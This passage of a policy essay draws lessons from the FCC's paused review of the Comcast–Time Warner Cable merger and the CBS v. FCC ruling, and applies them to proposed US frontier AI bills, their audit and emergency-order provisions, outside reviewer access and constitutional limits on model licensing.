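| 13 March 2015 | Wait for a court ruling on the contracts | Never restarted |

In August the FCC sent the companies a long list of questions, with answers due on 11 September. DISH asked for more time to reply because Comcast had not answered fully. A day later the companies filed an opposition of nearly 850 pages, including a new economic study of whether Comcast discriminated against channels it did not own. The FCC's *Commission Announces Extension of Time to File Replies to Responses and Oppositions* (2014) lists 29 answers that were incomplete or did not address the question. The FCC also said the study "perhaps could have been presented in the initial application". It gave outsiders three more weeks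 to reply and stopped its review clock at day 85.

The next pause came from a dispute with television programmers that weren't part of the merger. The FCC wanted the contracts under which the cable companies paid for their channels. CBS, Disney, Viacom and others agreed that officials should read the contracts, but did not want their prices to reach competitors through other companies' lawyers and consultants.

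Outsiders wanted the contracts to test a disputed prediction. Some opponents argued that a bigger Comcast would force programmers to accept lower prices, and that the programmers would recover the money from smaller cable companies and their customers. Comcast's economist said the merger was unlikely to change the company's bargaining position much. The FCC's Media Bureau, which ran the review, described the contracts in the *Order on Reconsideration* (2014) as probably the best available evidence.

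The programmers proposed that officials read the contracts first and release only the relevant ones, with names and sensitive details removed. The bureau refused because outsiders would then be unable to argue that officials had overlooked an important document. Instead, it let readers view the contracts only on a secure system that prevented copying, though they could take notes. The programmers objected to every person who had signed up to read the contracts.

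On 22 October the bureau suspended the filing deadlines because outsiders could not comment properly without the contracts. It did the same in AT&T's purchase of the satellite company DirecTV, which raised the same dispute. In November it rejected objections to 244 people and decided that a reader could see the contracts five business days after it dismissed an objection. The programmers persuaded a court to block access to the contracts while it considered their case. On 3 December the bureau restarted both reviews, and the FCC's *Order* (2014) of that day let lawyers and consultants for DISH, Netflix and others read the rest of the confidential files. This was a good compromise, because a dispute over one kind of document no longer kept outsiders from reading the others.

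Time Warner Cable then revealed that it had not handed over about 38,000 documents due on 11 September. It had wrongly withheld 7,000 as confidential communications with its lawyers and missed another 31,000 because of what it called a "vendor error". The FCC said its staff would have to rerun many of their searches and reconsider analyses they had thought complete (quoted in Meyer, *FCC stops Comcast, Time Warner Cable review*). On 22 December, at day 104, the agency paused the clock for three weeks.

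Time Warner Cable called this a procedural issue and said it had already supplied more than five million pages, according to Next TV's *FCC Re-Starts Comcast/TWC Shot Clock*. That volume makes an honest mistake more plausible, but it doesn't help someone whose argument depends on one of the missing files.

### Who bears the cost of delay

These pauses suggest that, in general, the applicant rather than the objector should bear the consequences of late documents. Comcast could not complete the purchase while the FCC waited for Time Warner Cable's files. Outsiders did not have to prove that the missing files contained anything damaging, and the companies gained nothing by sending them at the last minute.

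The FCC applied the rule imperfectly. It gave its staff three weeks to study the late files, but Cablefax (2014) reported that outsiders' replies were still due on 23 December. Most of the missing documents had apparently arrived the day before. Outsiders could still use the 15-day provision for new facts, and DISH was filing letters until April. But an extension would have helped a small group that had planned its work around the December deadline.

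The applicants also faced delays they had not caused. The programmers started the dispute over the contracts, which held up AT&T as well as Comcast. That is harder to justify than making Time Warner Cable wait because its own documents were late. In December the FCC reduced the unfairness by letting the reviews continue without the contracts, but in March it stopped the clock again to await the court's ruling.

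As Benton's *FCC Delays Comcast-Time Warner Cable Review Again as New Documents Found* points out, stopping the 180-day review clock had no real legal effect, since the FCC could have taken longer anyway. Suspending the filing deadlines did matter, because outsiders could otherwise have lost their chance to reply before they could read the evidence.

The rule works only if the applicant needs permission. Google lost no sales by publishing its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, because people were already using the model. Even if developers needed a licence, the wrong deadline could undo the rule. If approval became automatic after 30 days, a developer could submit its worst test results on day 29 unless the regulator could pause the deadline.

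### CBS v. FCC

The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the FCC in the programmers' case on 8 May 2015. Tatel (2015) wrote the opinion in *CBS Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* for all three judges, as he later did in the FlyersRights case.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorises it. The FCC's rules allow disclosure on a "persuasive showing" of the reasons for it. The court interpreted the agency's 1998 policy as requiring that disclosure be in the public interest, that its benefits outweigh its harms, and that the information be a "necessary link in a chain of evidence".

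The judges found that the FCC met the first two requirements, because outside readers would help it make a sounder decision and the protective order made the risks minimal. But the bureau had called the contracts "highly relevant" and "central" without explaining why they were necessary. Officials might have been able to use other evidence, or a less revealing version of the contracts. In Qwest v. FCC (2000), the same court had blocked the release of raw telephone audit data partly because the agency had not shown why hypothetical examples or combined figures would not be enough.

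The court also rejected the five-day rule. For about 15 years the FCC had kept disputed documents from outsiders until the commissioners and, if necessary, a court had ruled. Under the new rule, a programmer would have had five days to get help from the commissioners or an emergency court order. The bureau had neither acknowledged the change in practice nor explained the need for speed. Tatel noted that officials could read the contracts throughout the dispute. The FCC complained that the programmers had challenged all 266 requests for access, but about 230 of those challenges raised the same general objection, which one ruling could settle.

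The FCC could still allow outsiders to read such contracts. The judges left it free to clarify or amend its policy, to test whether outsiders' comments, rather than the documents themselves, are necessary, and even to drop the necessity test. It could also keep the five-day rule if it gave a justification.

Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the merger, called the ruling relatively narrow. But according to Benton's *Court Vacates FCC Third Party Contract Decision*, the group worried that outsiders would have to prove they needed documents they had not yet read. In this case the FCC had to justify disclosure, because it had decided to open the files without waiting for a request. But necessity is a poor test, whoever has to meet it. Officials can usually reach some decision without help, and outsiders are useful mainly because they may notice what officials miss, which nobody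 can show in advance.

The FCC lost because it had not followed or properly changed its own policy. A legislature that wanted independent experts to check AI test results could avoid this problem by writing access under a protective order into the law. It could also give developers a short period to challenge particular experts before those experts see anything.

### How the merger ended

The companies abandoned the Comcast merger on 24 April 2015, before the court ruled. The Justice Department and the FCC had told them of serious concerns about competition. When the FCC dismissed the applications five days later, its review clock was at day 165, although 293 days had passed since the July notice.

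There is no good evidence that the late documents or the pauses caused the deal to fail. They gave opponents more time, and Comcast had hoped for a decision in the first quarter of 2015. But the FCC approved AT&T's purchase of DirecTV that July, even though the contract dispute had delayed that review too. Charter Communications, another cable company, bought Time Warner Cable in 2016. The FCC had paused that review for 15 days after the companies submitted new documents around the holidays, according to Benton's *FCC Pauses Shot Clock on Charter-TWC Review*. Charter said it expected the agency to want to give the public time to comment.

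The protective order in the Comcast case required Netflix, DISH, Free Press and others to return or destroy the confidential documents, and barred them from using what they had learned in any other proceeding. In May 2015 they certified that they had complied. When Charter applied to buy Time Warner Cable, opponents who had read the company's files for the Comcast case had to ask for access again.

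## Audits and hearings in the bills before Congress

Comcast needed the FCC's permission to buy Time Warner Cable, so the deal could not go ahead while the agency waited for documents. An American AI developer does not need permission to release a model, but several proposals before Congress would let the government block one it considers dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them as they stood on 4 December: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft.

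Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte and revised it in November without his formal support.

| Proposal | Approval before release | Who assesses | Who can block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Not required | Auditors and verifiers hired by the developer | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Displaced |
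| FRONTIER Act, revised | Not required | Independent verifiers | Federal government | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Required | Independent verifiers | Federal government | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Model must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Kept |
| Anthropic's draft | Not required | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Displaced |

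None of these bills is law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 or more to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto by President Trump.

### What the July bill offers the public

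The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), leaves the release decision with the developer, so outsiders would still have no government approval to contest. Large developers would have to register with the Commerce Department, but the registration covers their owners, offices and contacts, not their models' safety.

Like SB 53, the bill would require a transparency report before or when a developer releases a new frontier model. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a 22-day delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro could cost a developer up to $22 million. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in to the scheme, could also ask a judge to order the developer to comply, whereas SB 53's own remedy is a fine.

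Only these officials could bring such a case. If the US attorney general sued, no state could bring a new case over the same violations, and any state case already under way would have to pause, even if it were stronger than the federal one.

A developer that released a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons would have to send its report to Commerce, but could wait to publish it until the first release without those obligations. This exception might cover a preview like Claude Mythos Preview, in which case anyone who objected to Anthropic's choice of partners would have had no public report to read.

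The public would have more influence over the rules than over the release of any model. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write regulations on safety frameworks, the licensing of verifiers, and which changes to a model require a new report. The bill requires public notice and comment by citing section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which also lets any interested person petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. A researcher could use that right to ask for a rule requiring developers to list every dangerous-capability test, but not to contest a release.

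The July bill does not provide for citizen suits against developers. The only private suit it expressly allows is against a verifier whose wilful misconduct has killed or seriously injured someone. The injured person, or a representative of the person killed, needs clear and convincing evidence. Otherwise, a licensed verifier is immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed.

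The verifiers are private organisations that Commerce would license to check developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would read unredacted material, interview staff, and report to Commerce and the developer at least every six months. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

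If the Under Secretary or an attorney general considered a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the full text in private. A researcher would have to persuade one of these officials to act, but this is still better than SB 53, which has no procedure for contesting redactions. The federal bill also exempts the verifiers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, so a request like the one FlyersRights made for Boeing's files would fail at the outset.

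### Emergency orders that expire

The July bill lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary can start with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and has ten days after receiving the order to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of that request, show the developer all the information behind the order, and prove that adequate evidence supports it.

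Nobody else would have a right to the hearing, so a safety group or a customer could not use it to argue that an order was too weak or too broad. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional orders, which would go to Congress within three days.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The Secretary can replace it with a final order only while it is still in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after deciding the case. If the hearing ran past the 45 days, the restriction would end, and the Secretary could not issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it.

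The time limits protect developers from a temporary ban that lasts for years, but they also give developers a reason to want a slow hearing. The FCC dealt with a similar problem by stopping its clock when documents were late. The July bill has no such provision, even for delays the developer causes.

The bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order before a final one exists, except for constitutional claims. Commerce's ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June lasted 18 days, so under the bill a customer such as Legion LegalTech could have brought only a constitutional claim. Once an order is final, the bill does not say that only the developer can challenge it, so a customer with an injury could probably do so.

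An outsider would find it very hard to force Commerce to act. The Secretary "may" issue an emergency order, and courts presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents, but the Under Secretary has no duty to review their reports.

Federal officials could also restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency procedure. A developer could sue over an informal demand made on that ground, and so fight the improvised requests of 2026. Commerce might reply that a particular export control has a different purpose, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

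### Licensing, testing and Anthropic's draft

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get approval before a release, which would give outsiders a government decision to challenge. Hashim and colleagues do not report who could object to an application, or when. If the MONITOR Act does not settle these points, the Administrative Procedure Act would let someone with standing sue over an approval. Unlike the nuclear licensing rules, it would not require a public notice or hearing for each application.

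As with the Comcast merger, an unfinished review would hold up the applicant, unless the law treated overdue applications as approved. If Commerce unreasonably delayed its decision, the developer could ask a judge to compel one.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which might benefit a company such as Hugging Face. Liability would be less useful to a researcher seeking a missing report, because it compensates for past harm.

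The emergency powers in the SAFE draft would start almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Trump signed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. The sponsors may still change the text. They were seeking comments from experts and safety leaders in November, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so a campaign group could ask for notice and intervention rights now.

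Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, Commerce would need a federal court order to block a model. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

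Anthropic has some reason to want a judge involved, after the unexplained letter it received in June. A court case would also help outsiders, because federal cases are normally public, even if some evidence is under seal, and a campaign group could ask to file a brief. But a case would happen only if Commerce wanted to block the model. The draft would also leave Commerce with no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

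Anthropic has since changed its position. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would let the government block unsafe models and would place independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework for federal AI charters, which is not yet a bill, would reserve seats on AI companies' boards for a public-interest advocate and a union representative, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). These directors would hear about a risky release before it happened, but would probably owe the company a duty of confidentiality.

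### State laws

The July FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the bill's targets.

Outsiders would benefit from the exchange's daily penalties, mandatory audits, and enforcement by any state that opted in. But they would lose some protection, because the federal ban on misleading statements covers only those that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, whereas SB 53 also covers false statements about catastrophic risk made elsewhere.

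California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack would probably survive the July bill, because the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. But the state's attorney general could no longer rely on a breach of SB 53 as evidence of an unlawful business practice.

Earlier proposals have lost support because they would pre-empt state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considered the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. Trahan's November revision would displace only weaker state laws "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Anthropic has said that the pre-emption wording in its own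 draft was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

If a federal law set only minimum requirements, states could add the public rights it left out. California may soon try something stronger. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state's governor has recommended giving it the power to shut down a model in an emergency and having independent evaluators oversee every major AI company. Wiblin considers a court challenge a bigger threat to such rules than Congress.

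### The White House accord

For now, the main federal commitment to outside audits is voluntary. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on internal and external auditors to assess safety.

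Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire the outside auditors. According to Reuters, minimum standards for developers' internal controls are due a month later, so developers may have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Schiff argued that the profit motive and global competition make voluntary promises hard to keep, because a cautious company risks falling behind. An outsider cannot sue over a broken moral commitment. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor was checking its models, a state attorney general could treat the claim as deceptive under consumer protection law. A real but poor audit would be much harder to challenge.

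### How outside reviewers get access

A few outside groups had examined developers' confidential material before any of these proposals, on terms the developers agreed to. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review its pilot report on sabotage risk, and METR published its own assessment. Anthropic's policy on heavily redacted risk reports also provides for public findings, as do OpenAI's agreements with the four assessors it chose to work on its premises.

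A reviewer might not control what it publishes. In August 2025 METR disclosed that it had evaluated GPT-5 under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR said this condition had not applied to the other reports on its website. A company can reasonably check a report for secrets, but readers cannot tell whether the company also removed criticism.

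The July bill is stricter. A verifier must send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so officials see the text before the developer can negotiate over it. The verifier must also describe any important limits on its access, and the developer's security rules for verifiers must be narrowly tailored to protect business secrets. Auditors who check only whether a developer has followed its own framework have less protection, because the developer may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes.

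Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job.

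Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can share more than an agreement allows while doing assigned work, and a company can enforce a legitimate secrecy rule in a way that frightens other staff. The dispute shows why an access agreement should specify what employees may tell a reviewer and who settles disagreements. The July bill gives verifiers access to a developer's personnel but does not expressly protect employees who speak to them. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but do not list outside evaluators.

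### Can auditors stand in for outside challengers?

Auditors can solve the problem that defeated FlyersRights, whose experts never saw the test results they needed. They can read the whole file, question the engineers and keep trade secrets confidential. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the July bill for using the industry's specialists while the Commerce Department sets the licensing criteria and steps in only when a catastrophe is imminent. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers would adapt better.

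One objection is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier, which may want to be hired again. In Hashim's article on Anthropic's draft, Bullock predicts that evaluators who certify themselves would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

An experiment on factory pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, supports this worry. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit when it was actually higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported much more honestly and the factories polluted less. An AI audit requires more judgement than a pollution reading, so a biased auditor might be even harder to catch.

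The July bill deals with part of the problem. Commerce would license only verifiers that showed independence from the AI industry. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the failure and the developer had ignored its advice. Commerce could also order extra assessments to check a verifier's findings. But developers would still choose their own verifiers, and the bill does not bar them from replacing one after a critical report.

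Commerce could assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers. The government could also do the verification itself, as the SAFE draft proposes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to assess, a government-run system could be faster and more independent. Such a system would need scarce technical staff, and its evaluators might come under political pressure, a concern after the secret reviews of 2026.

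In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), dozens of groups and individuals asked for mandatory audits alongside binding federal safety standards.

Even an honest auditor does not fully replace an outside challenger. Under the July bill, the verifier assesses whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh the catastrophic risks. A hospital might care more about one kind of attack, and a biosecurity researcher might dispute how the verifier weighed the benefits, but neither could make the verifier respond. Congress could let outsiders submit evidence to a verifier and require it to explain in its public report how it dealt with the main points. That would cost little and expose no secrets.

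### Constitutional limits on licensing a model

A developer that lost a licensing dispute would probably claim that the law violated its freedom of speech. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The Supreme Court is especially suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and prove its case there.

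Anthropic's draft comes closest to that procedure, because it would require Commerce to persuade a judge before blocking a model. Under the July bill, a developer might have to wait up to 45 days before a court could hear an ordinary challenge.

But the strict safeguards may not apply. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, even though the code was also speech. The government could use the same argument to defend a licence for a model that can break into computers. A licence that depended on the information in a model's answers, such as instructions for making a pathogen, would be harder to defend. The courts have not settled how these cases apply to releasing an AI model.

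Constitutional limits could shorten the time outsiders have to object. If a court treated a model licence like film censorship, Congress could not safely copy the 60-day filing window and year-long hearings of nuclear licensing. Congress would have to let outsiders see the safety documents when the developer applied, so that they could prepare their objections in time for a short review.

Private verifiers raise a separate problem, because Congress cannot simply hand government power to private companies. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme that a private company helps run, because the FCC makes the final decisions. A licensing law should be safe on this point if verifiers only advise and Commerce makes the final decisions.

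The government evaluators in the SAFE draft would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts official searches. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners could not get a neutral review before complying. The Court has been more willing to allow inspections without that review in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and gun sales. Congress could more easily defend unannounced access to AI companies if it first set up a detailed regulatory scheme for them, as it did for nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site every day.
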